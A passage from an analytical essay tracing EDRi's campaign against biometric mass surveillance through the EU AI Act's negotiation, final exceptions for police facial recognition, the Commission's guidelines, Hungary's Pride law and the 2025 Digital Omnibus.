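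This was the closest EU lawmakers came to EDRi's demand. Jakubowska and Sarah Chander, who led EDRi's work on AI, called it "in many ways a win" in Social Europe's *European Parliament on AI Act* (2023). They credited MEPs with listening to more than 250,000 people but did not explain the figure, which was over three times the number who had signed the citizens' initiative. They also noted that Parliament had not banned AI that profiles migrants or helps border guards push people back illegally, and had refused to let public-interest groups complain on behalf of others.

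### A ban for the right reasons

Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions* reports that by November 2023 Parliament's negotiators were considering allowing limited live identification by police in return for bans elsewhere. In *The EU wants to make facial recognition history*, Jakubowska warned that lawmakers might claim to be protecting human rights while doing the opposite. She wrote that the industry had all but told lawmakers that the proof its systems worked was secret and that they should take its word for it. She doubted that such unreliable systems would help in an emergency.

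Asking for proof was reasonable, and police in London have since provided some, at least for finding wanted people. But better results would weaken this argument, so it was a risky one for Jakubowska, who had said since 2019 that accuracy was not the main issue. Most of the article makes stronger arguments. She pointed out that Serbia's government had twice used the "narrow" exceptions in the Commission's draft to try to legalise thousands of Huawei cameras. The attempts show that a government could treat the exceptions as a model for a national law. She thought safeguards could not solve this because people would still have to "look over their shoulder" wherever they went.

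### The December deal and the change that followed

The final trilogue, the negotiation between Parliament, Council and Commission, began on 6 December 2023 and took more than 36 hours. An official who was there told Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann that the negotiators reached the bans only at six in the morning, exhausted after a night of talks (*France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, 2025). Henning published the Council's proposed text in *The Member States’ Wish List*. Brando Benifei, Parliament's Social Democrat lead negotiator, opposed the Council's demands, while his liberal counterpart Dragoș Tudorache reportedly supported them for at least part of the talks.

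Parliament gave up its full ban on live identification but got tighter conditions than the Council wanted. The Council had listed 19 types of offence for which police could look for suspects, and the final law has 16. In an emergency, police must ask for authorisation within 24 hours of starting, instead of the 48 the Council had proposed. The final law is looser than the Council's text on one point, because it lets police search for missing persons as well as victims of abduction, trafficking and sexual exploitation.

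The negotiators also agreed to limit retrospective RBI to targeted searches for people convicted or suspected of serious crimes, according to Biometric Update's *EU’s provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation*. But officials then turned the deal into legal text in technical talks, and the version of 22 December let police use retrospective identification in some cases without a court's approval. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal MEP who had worked on the law, called the result an "attack on civil rights" in Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an ‘attack on civil rights’*. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024) reports that she blamed Spain, which chaired the Council, for a text that departed from the agreement on crucial points. The Reclaim Your Face campaign's *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance* says that governments,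 reportedly led by France, forced Parliament to give way.

Article 26(10) of the enacted Act requires police looking for a suspect or convicted person in recordings to request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. The offence does not have to be serious. Police need no authorisation to identify a potential suspect for the first time if they rely on objective facts directly linked to the offence. This exemption would probably have covered the search that produced Mr H's name. His one added protection would have been that police could not take a decision that harmed him legally based on the match alone.

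Hahn complained that the law did not define when "retrospective" identification begins, so it might mean a few minutes after filming. The Act treats identification without significant delay as real-time, but it does not specify a number of minutes. According to Galaxus' *EU draft law promoting facial recognition*, which relies on reporting by Netzpolitik, Jakubowska worried that without a list of crimes, police could use the technology to enforce any national criminal law, such as Poland's restrictions on abortion. Police would still have to show strict necessity under the Law Enforcement Directive, as the European Commission's *Recital 94* confirms. That should be difficult for a minor offence, if national authorities apply the test properly.

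### What became law

Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The Council approved it on 21 May. The table compares the final text with EDRi's demands and the earlier texts. The Council column gives the position it brought to the December 2023 trilogue.

| Practice | EDRi's demand | Commission, April 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Council, December 2023 | Enacted, 2024 |
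|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time RBI by police in public | Full ban | Ban with exceptions | Full ban | Ban with three exceptions, 19 offences | Ban with three exceptions, 16 offences |
| Retrospective RBI | Full ban in public spaces | High-risk, no ban | Ban, except for serious crime with a judge's approval | High-risk, with notice to regulators | High-risk, with authorisation for some police searches |
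| RBI by private and non-police bodies | Same ban as for police | No ban | Same ban on real-time use; no exception for retrospective use | No ban | No ban; GDPR applies |
| Emotion recognition | Full ban | No ban | Ban at work, in education, by police and at borders | Ban at work and in education | Ban at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Biometric categorisation | Ban in public spaces, or by traits such as gender or ethnicity | No ban | Ban for sensitive traits, including gender | Ban, except where a trait is linked to a specific crime or threat | Ban on inferring race, politics, union membership, religion, sex life or orientation, with a police carve-out |
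| Face scraping | Ban on untargeted scraping; no police use of private face databases | No ban | Ban on untargeted scraping | Ban on untargeted scraping | Ban on untargeted scraping |

EDRi did best on face scraping, the practice behind Clearview AI's database. Even the governments accepted a ban on scraping. EDRi did worst on remote identification by private and non-police bodies. The GDPR still restricts these bodies, and national regulators have already prohibited some of their uses of the technology, according to the European Commission's *Recital 39*.

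Article 5, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, sets out the three exceptions for live identification by police:

- a targeted search for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or a search for missing persons;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine present or foreseeable threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding or identifying a suspect in one of the 16 listed types of offence, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in that country.

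Police must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database, although in urgent cases they may register it later. A judge or an independent authority must then approve each use and limit its time, place and targets. If police start without approval in an emergency and are later refused, they must stop at once and delete the data. They must also notify two regulators. In Biometric Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act*, the law professor Douwe Korff, who had signed the May 2022 letter, objects that this notice may come only after the surveillance has taken place.

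None of these rules applies to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates it. France had pressed for this exclusion since at least November 2022, when its representative told other ambassadors that the exclusion had to stay "at all costs", according to minutes that Maggiore and colleagues obtained. They suggest that police could now freely monitor a climate protest if they had national security concerns. The word "exclusively" makes that doubtful, because a force that also uses the cameras for ordinary crime would seem to remain under the Act. The Court of Justice has also read national security exceptions narrowly in cases about phone data. Still, a government that invokes national security can keep the details secret, and regulators may struggle to check the claim.

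### Did the Act legalise live facial recognition?

In EDRi's *EU AI Act* (2023), published the day after the deal, Jakubowska said it was hard to be excited about a law that had "taken steps to legalise live public facial recognition across the bloc". EDRi acknowledged in the same statement that the conditions were narrower than governments had wanted.

The Act does not "legalise" live biometric identification in the sense of giving police a power they can use. Article 5(5) leaves each member state to decide whether to allow it, and a state that does must pass a law setting out the purposes, offences and procedure. Without that law, the ban applies in full. Under *Recital 38*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Act is also "not intended to provide the legal basis" for police to process personal data. Before the Act, police could try to justify a live system under the general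 terms of the Law Enforcement Directive. Recital 38 rules this out, so police in a country that passes no new law have less scope to use such systems than before.

The same recital also has a drawback for EDRi because it makes the Act's rules on live identification take precedence over the directive's Article 10, the strict necessity test for biometric data. In *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Alice Giannini and Sarah Tas fear that this could let the Act bypass limits that exist because many countries never passed specific rules on police biometrics. But they too conclude that police can use the exceptions only if national law allows it.

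Jakubowska's phrase is easier to defend as a political prediction. A government that wanted live facial recognition in 2019 had to make its own case that scanning a crowd could ever be strictly necessary. Now it can cite three purposes the EU has approved and copy an existing procedure. Italy's decree of August 2026 follows that pattern. "Taken steps" is therefore fair, but the Reclaim Your Face coalition's later charge that the Act gave governments "carte blanche" is wrong, because the Act lists the eligible offences and requires authorisation.

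The rules on live biometric identification can differ between member states. Any state can ban its use by police without exceptions or extend the ban to private companies, as EDRi later advised campaigners. Neither the AI Act's ban on police use nor its exceptions bind Ireland, because it has an opt-out from EU policing rules, according to Recital 40 of the Act.

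## Applying and contesting the rules, 2024–2026

Once the AI Act was settled, EDRi could no longer hope for a single European ban, and Jakubowska turned to what campaigners could do with the law they had. In EDRi's *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* (2024), she wrote that the bans were "dangerously watered down" but that there were "some silver linings". One was that the EU had accepted, despite opposition from industry and conservative lawmakers, that it must ban AI systems incompatible with a democratic society. She also wrote that the Act "legitimises" the practices it permits. Four weeks later, in a longer guide for EDRi, she wrote only that it "risks legitimising" them. The weaker wording suits the guide's strategy, which assumes that national parliaments, regulators and courts can still stop these practices.

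### From one law to twenty-seven

Police can use the Act's exceptions for live identification only if a national law authorises it, so the guide focuses on campaigning in the member states. Jakubowska concedes that campaigning in up to 27 countries instead of at EU level could make the work "a lot harder".

Jakubowska's first choice is a national ban on all remote biometric identification, live and retrospective, by anyone. The guide offers a one-sentence model clause and names Germany and Austria as the countries most likely to adopt it. Before governments finally approved the Act, Austria had objected that the exceptions were "too far-reaching". Where a ban has little support, Jakubowska suggests that campaigners stop the government from passing an authorising law. This is probably the better option in most countries, because it leaves the strictest rule in place, whereas a bill to ban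 the technology gives the technology's supporters something to amend, as EDRi had learned in Brussels. But Jakubowska points out that the next government can try again to pass an authorising law.

If a government does legislate, campaigners try to make the exceptions as narrow as possible. Suppose the government wants police to look for a suspected drug trafficker at a railway station. Campaigners would first ask it to leave suspects out of the national law, since states can choose to adopt just one or two of the three exceptions. If that failed, they would ask it to remove drug trafficking from the list of offences, because catching the perpetrator is less urgent than in some other crimes. They could also ask for a sentence threshold of six years instead of four. The guide wrongly describes this threshold as a minimum sentence. Under the Act, it applies to the maximum sentence for an offence,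 so a six-year threshold would probably still cover most serious trafficking.

If trafficking stays in the national law, that law can still require a judge's approval for every use, with no exemption for emergencies. Police must then set out how serious and how likely the harm would be if they did not use the system, and weigh that harm against the effects on everyone at the station. On Jakubowska's reading, they also need very strong grounds to believe that the suspect is in the area and cannot run the cameras in case he passes, which would rule out deployments like London's.

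Her most ambitious argument rests on Article 5(2), which lets police use live identification only to "confirm the identity of the specifically targeted individual". She concludes that police may not identify anyone except their target, and that they must already know who the target is, so "fishing expeditions would never be allowed". The law professor Douwe Korff supports the second conclusion by analogy with a Court of Justice ruling on airline passenger records.

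The first conclusion follows from the text. The second goes too far if knowing who someone is means knowing their name. The Act expressly allows the "identification" of suspects, and police may have a clear picture of a robber they cannot name. A more natural reading is that police must start with a particular person, known by name or face. That would still rule out most speculative searches.

After the cameras have been used, campaigners can complain to the national authority that enforces the AI Act or to the data protection authority, and can challenge the national law in court. The guide suggests arguing that the cameras infringed the rights of every innocent person they scanned. That argument would apply to every use under any of the three exceptions, and a court would be reluctant to interpret the exceptions in a way that made them all useless. To accept the argument, it would more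 likely have to hold that the exceptions themselves breach the EU Charter, which returns to the 2020 paper's argument.

### Private companies and recorded footage

The guide's summary says the Act already prohibits remote biometric identification by private companies and by public bodies other than the police, but a later section says the Act "does not ban" live identification by such bodies in public. To reconcile the two statements, Jakubowska cites Recital 39, on regulators' past decisions against such uses. She infers from it that no company could ever rely on the GDPR's exceptions, such as explicit consent or substantial public interest.

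The recital cannot support that much. It reports decisions that regulators took in particular cases, and a recital cannot create a ban that a law's articles leave out. The Commission's later guidelines also confirm that a business detecting crime on its "own behalf" falls outside the Act's ban on live identification. The GDPR makes it very hard for a supermarket to scan everyone who walks in, and campaigners have a good chance of winning such cases. But they should argue each one under the GDPR before a data protection authority.

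The guide was also due to include a part on retrospective identification in July or August 2024, but that part had not appeared by November. The summary's only claim on the subject is that police cannot use the technology until their country has updated its laws to meet the Act's conditions, which amounts to a de facto ban. Article 26(10) allows states to pass stricter laws, but it does not require them to update their laws before police can run retrospective searches, although police still need a legal basis under the Law Enforcement Directive.

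According to EDRi's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), Austrian police used facial recognition to identify participants in a climate demonstration in Vienna. The Austrian group epicenter.works complained to the data protection authority that the practice had no clear legal basis.

### The Commission's guidelines

The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on the banned practices, and Jakubowska had named influencing them as the first task for campaigners in her guide. In January 2025 EDRi, Access Now, Amnesty International and others sent the Commission their requests. They warned that companies would pass off emotion recognition as a health or safety tool to escape the ban, and asked the Commission to define the difference clearly, as Biometric Update's *Rights groups urge priority to human rights in AI Act implementation* reports.

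The European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans took effect. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They confirm that the exceptions apply only where a national law authorises them. They also state that police may not use live identification to identify a shoplifter, and that when police use it to search for a kidnapped child, they must define an area and a time limit.

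EDRi says the Commission took up its recommendations "to a large extent". It credits a group of about 20 member organisations and allies, together with the Protect Not Surveil coalition. Its main example is national security, where it says the guidelines resolved its criticism of a blanket exception.

The guidelines partly resolved this by treating the prevention of crime and of threats to public security as law enforcement, so police cannot escape the Act by calling a protest a security risk. If an intelligence agency lends its system to the police for ordinary work, even temporarily, the Act covers that work. But the Act does not apply if an intelligence agency asks a private operator to run live facial recognition to gather intelligence. The agency's own use also stays outside the Act if it shares the equipment with police. To exploit these exclusions, a government would have to misdescribe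 police work, which is harder than relying on a blanket exception.

EDRi got less than it wanted on two other points. The guidelines exclude border crossing points from the ban because the Act does, although the street leading to one normally counts as a public space. They also weaken the guide's reading of "confirm the identity" where police fear an attack. The Commission considers that the exception for threats does not require police to be looking for one specific person, and may cover following several "terrorists on the move" who are linked to the same threat.

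### Hungary's Pride law

Hungary was the first serious test of the ban. In March 2025 its parliament passed three amendments without public consultation, according to EFF, an American digital rights group. eucrim's *Hungary* explains how they work together. Public events now had to comply with a 2021 law that restricted depicting and promoting homosexuality and gender change to under-18s, so police could ban a Pride march. Anyone who attended a banned march risked a fine of up to €500. Police could use facial recognition on anyone suspected of a petty offence, a group that now included people who attended a banned march.

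Brando Benifei, who negotiated the Act for Parliament, told Euronews that the plan was illegal and would be "the first big test" of the law. János Bóka, Hungary's minister for EU affairs, denied that Pride was banned, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*.

EDRi worked on a legal response with the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe and ILGA-Europe, an LGBTI rights organisation. They argued that punishing someone for attending a march is not one of the Act's three permitted purposes for live identification, and that Hungary could not avoid EU law by classifying attendance as an infraction. ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* points out that the same power would let police film jaywalkers, identify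 them in real time and investigate them on the spot.

If police identify marchers as they pass, this argument is very strong. A Commission spokesperson said that legality under the Act would depend on whether the police used real-time or retrospective recognition. The guidelines suggest that a short delay would not help Hungary much, since photographing someone on a mobile device and submitting the picture for an immediate search may count as real-time. But if officers searched their footage a week later, the ban would not apply. Article 26(10) forbids untargeted retrospective searches with no link to a criminal offence, which would probably rule out tracking people down for a petty fine, but it was not due to apply until August 2026. Until then, Hungary would have had to show under the Law Enforcement Directive that identifying marchers was strictly necessary, which is hard to believe for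 an offence with a €500 fine.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier at first said the Commission would not hesitate to act to uphold EU law, according to heise online's *Pride parades*. More than a year later, EDRi complained in its annual report of the Commission's "ongoing silence". TrueQueer, an LGBTQ news site, quoted the Commission as "assessing the reply provided by the Hungarian authorities", so it may have asked questions. The penalties for breaking the bans became enforceable only on 2 August 2025, after that year's Budapest march. The Commission did not need to wait for them, because the bans themselves had applied since February and the EU treaties let it take a government to court for breaking EU law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that no authority had announced any enforcement of the bans a year after they took effect.

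The police banned the June 2025 Budapest march, but it took place anyway. The organisers estimated the crowd at 350,000 to 400,000 (Czene, 2026, *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot*). EDRi rightly calls this "a significant achievement in itself", but the marchers deserve most of the credit, and many came for reasons that had little to do with the AI Act. HVG's *Itt vannak a legjobb képek* (2026) reports that much of the crowd came more to oppose the government than to support LGBTQ people. EDRi's report does not say whether police used facial recognition on the marchers.

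In September the police also banned Pécs Pride, planned for 4 October. Its organisers faced up to a year in prison, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed Pride event challenged*. ECNL and its two civil liberties partners again asked the Commission to start infringement proceedings.

The change came from a court ruling and an election. In April 2026 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Hungary's 2021 law breached EU law. ILGA-Europe's *Infringement ruling tests whether Magyar will Put pro-EU commitments into practice* lists a breach of the GDPR among the court's reasons. The case began before the Pride amendments, so it did not cover the facial recognition power. Viktor Orbán also lost the election in April, and Péter Magyar became prime minister in May.

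Police allowed the Budapest march on 27 June 2026, although the 2025 amendments were still in force. Organisers counted at least 50,000 people. Szabolcs Hegyi of the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union told Czene that he suspected the change of government explained the different decision. If he was right, the march depended on the government's goodwill, and a less friendly government could have used the same law against the marchers. Magyar had said earlier in June that he was ready to amend the law if civil society groups thought it necessary, according to RTL's *A Pride-törvény módosítását és az azonos neműek házasságát is megvitatná a kormány* (2026). Nine days later, some of these groups asked him to repeal it, as HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026) reports.

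On 13 October 2026, Hungary's parliament voted 139 to 51 to remove the 2021 law's restrictions on depicting homosexuality and gender change to minors, according to *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). Orbán's government had used these provisions to ban Pride (Ellerton, *Hungarian Parliament Votes to Repeal the "Homo-Propaganda" Law*, 2026). Neither article mentions a repeal of the facial recognition power, which was still in force in June according to Kárpáti's *Szabad a Pride, de érvényben maradtak a jogszabályok*. If the power has survived, police can still use it against people suspected of any other petty offence.

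### National rulings and authorising laws

Elsewhere, EDRi's members did most of the work in their own countries. The cases below come from the network's annual report for 2025.

| Country | Challenger | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic | Iuridicum Remedium | Facial recognition at Prague Airport | Police switched it off |
| Greece | Homo Digitalis | "Smart Policing", for face and fingerprint checks during police stops | Data protection authority ruled it unlawful |
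| France | La Quadrature du Net | Briefcam video analysis software in the town of Moirans | Court in Grenoble ruled it illegal |
| Ireland | Digital Rights Ireland and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties | Biometric data for the Public Services Card | Data protection regulator found its collection and use illegal |
| Germany | Chaos Computer Club | Bavarian police's use of Palantir software, and federal police's sharing of biometric data | Two complaints |
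| Czech Republic | Iuridicum Remedium | Interior ministry's rules on biometric databases | Lawmakers approved them |

The clearest gain from the AI Act is the shutdown of biometric surveillance at Prague's airport. An airport's common areas count as public space, so the Act's ban began to apply there in February 2025. EDRi credits the shutdown to the Act and to years of criticism by Iuridicum Remedium.

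The AI Act contributed much less to the Greek victory. Homo Digitalis complained about the €4 million project in 2020, before the Commission had proposed the Act, and the authority ruled in December 2025. The system would have checked people whom officers had already stopped, many of them migrants, so it would not have counted as "remote" even under EDRi's proposed definition. The case shows that data protection law can stop projects that the AI Act's ban does not cover. It took five years, although the authorities halted the system before it was fully deployed.

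The Czech rules are the most worrying loss. EDRi says they get around the AI Act by indicating that police may put entire groups of people in biometric databases, even though the Act requires police to target individuals. Using such a database for live identification would be hard to reconcile with Article 5(2), however one interprets the word "confirm". EDRi's short account does not make clear whether the rules also authorise live identification.

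Italy's decree of August 2026 authorises police to use real-time biometric identification, though it was not yet in force that September. It appears to leave out the Act's exception for suspects, and Jakubowska's guide recommends this kind of partial authorisation as a fallback. Campaigners could still contest the decree's reliance on prosecutors. The Act requires approval from a judicial or independent administrative authority, and the Court of Justice held in a 2021 case about phone data that a prosecutor who directs the investigation is not independent enough to authorise access. Hungary's 2025 amendments could not authorise real-time identification under the Act, at least for petty offences, because member states may not add to the three purposes the Act allows.

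### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws, including the AI Act and the GDPR, and presented it as simplification. According to EDRi, the Commission and national governments argued that the existing laws burden businesses too heavily. After a draft leaked, EDRi brought together more than 130 organisations to ask the Commission not to reopen core protections, but EDRi found only "minor improvements" in the published version.

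Jakubowska was one of three managers who ran EDRi in the second half of 2025, between two executive directors. During that time her colleague Blue Duangdjai Tiyavorabun, a policy adviser, made the public case on AI, calling the Omnibus "a full-on betrayal of Europe's promise". Jakubowska's statement in the annual report is about a different dispute, over scanning private messages for child abuse material.

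"Betrayal" is too sweeping a word for what happened on biometric surveillance. The Omnibus did not postpone the existing bans, and it added new prohibitions that apply from 2 December 2026, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. Tiyavorabun's criticism is stronger for the rules on high-risk systems, which include outside testing and authorisation for some police searches of recorded footage. The Commission proposed giving companies and public bodies up to 16 more months to comply with these rules, which would move the deadline for remote biometric identification from August 2026 to December 2027.

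A delay is reasonable if the technical standards that manufacturers must meet are not ready. That reason is much weaker for the authorisation rule, since police do not need a technical standard to ask a judge for permission. Meanwhile, the Law Enforcement Directive still requires strict necessity, but the AI Act's explicit limits on retrospective searches would not yet protect someone police traced from protest footage.
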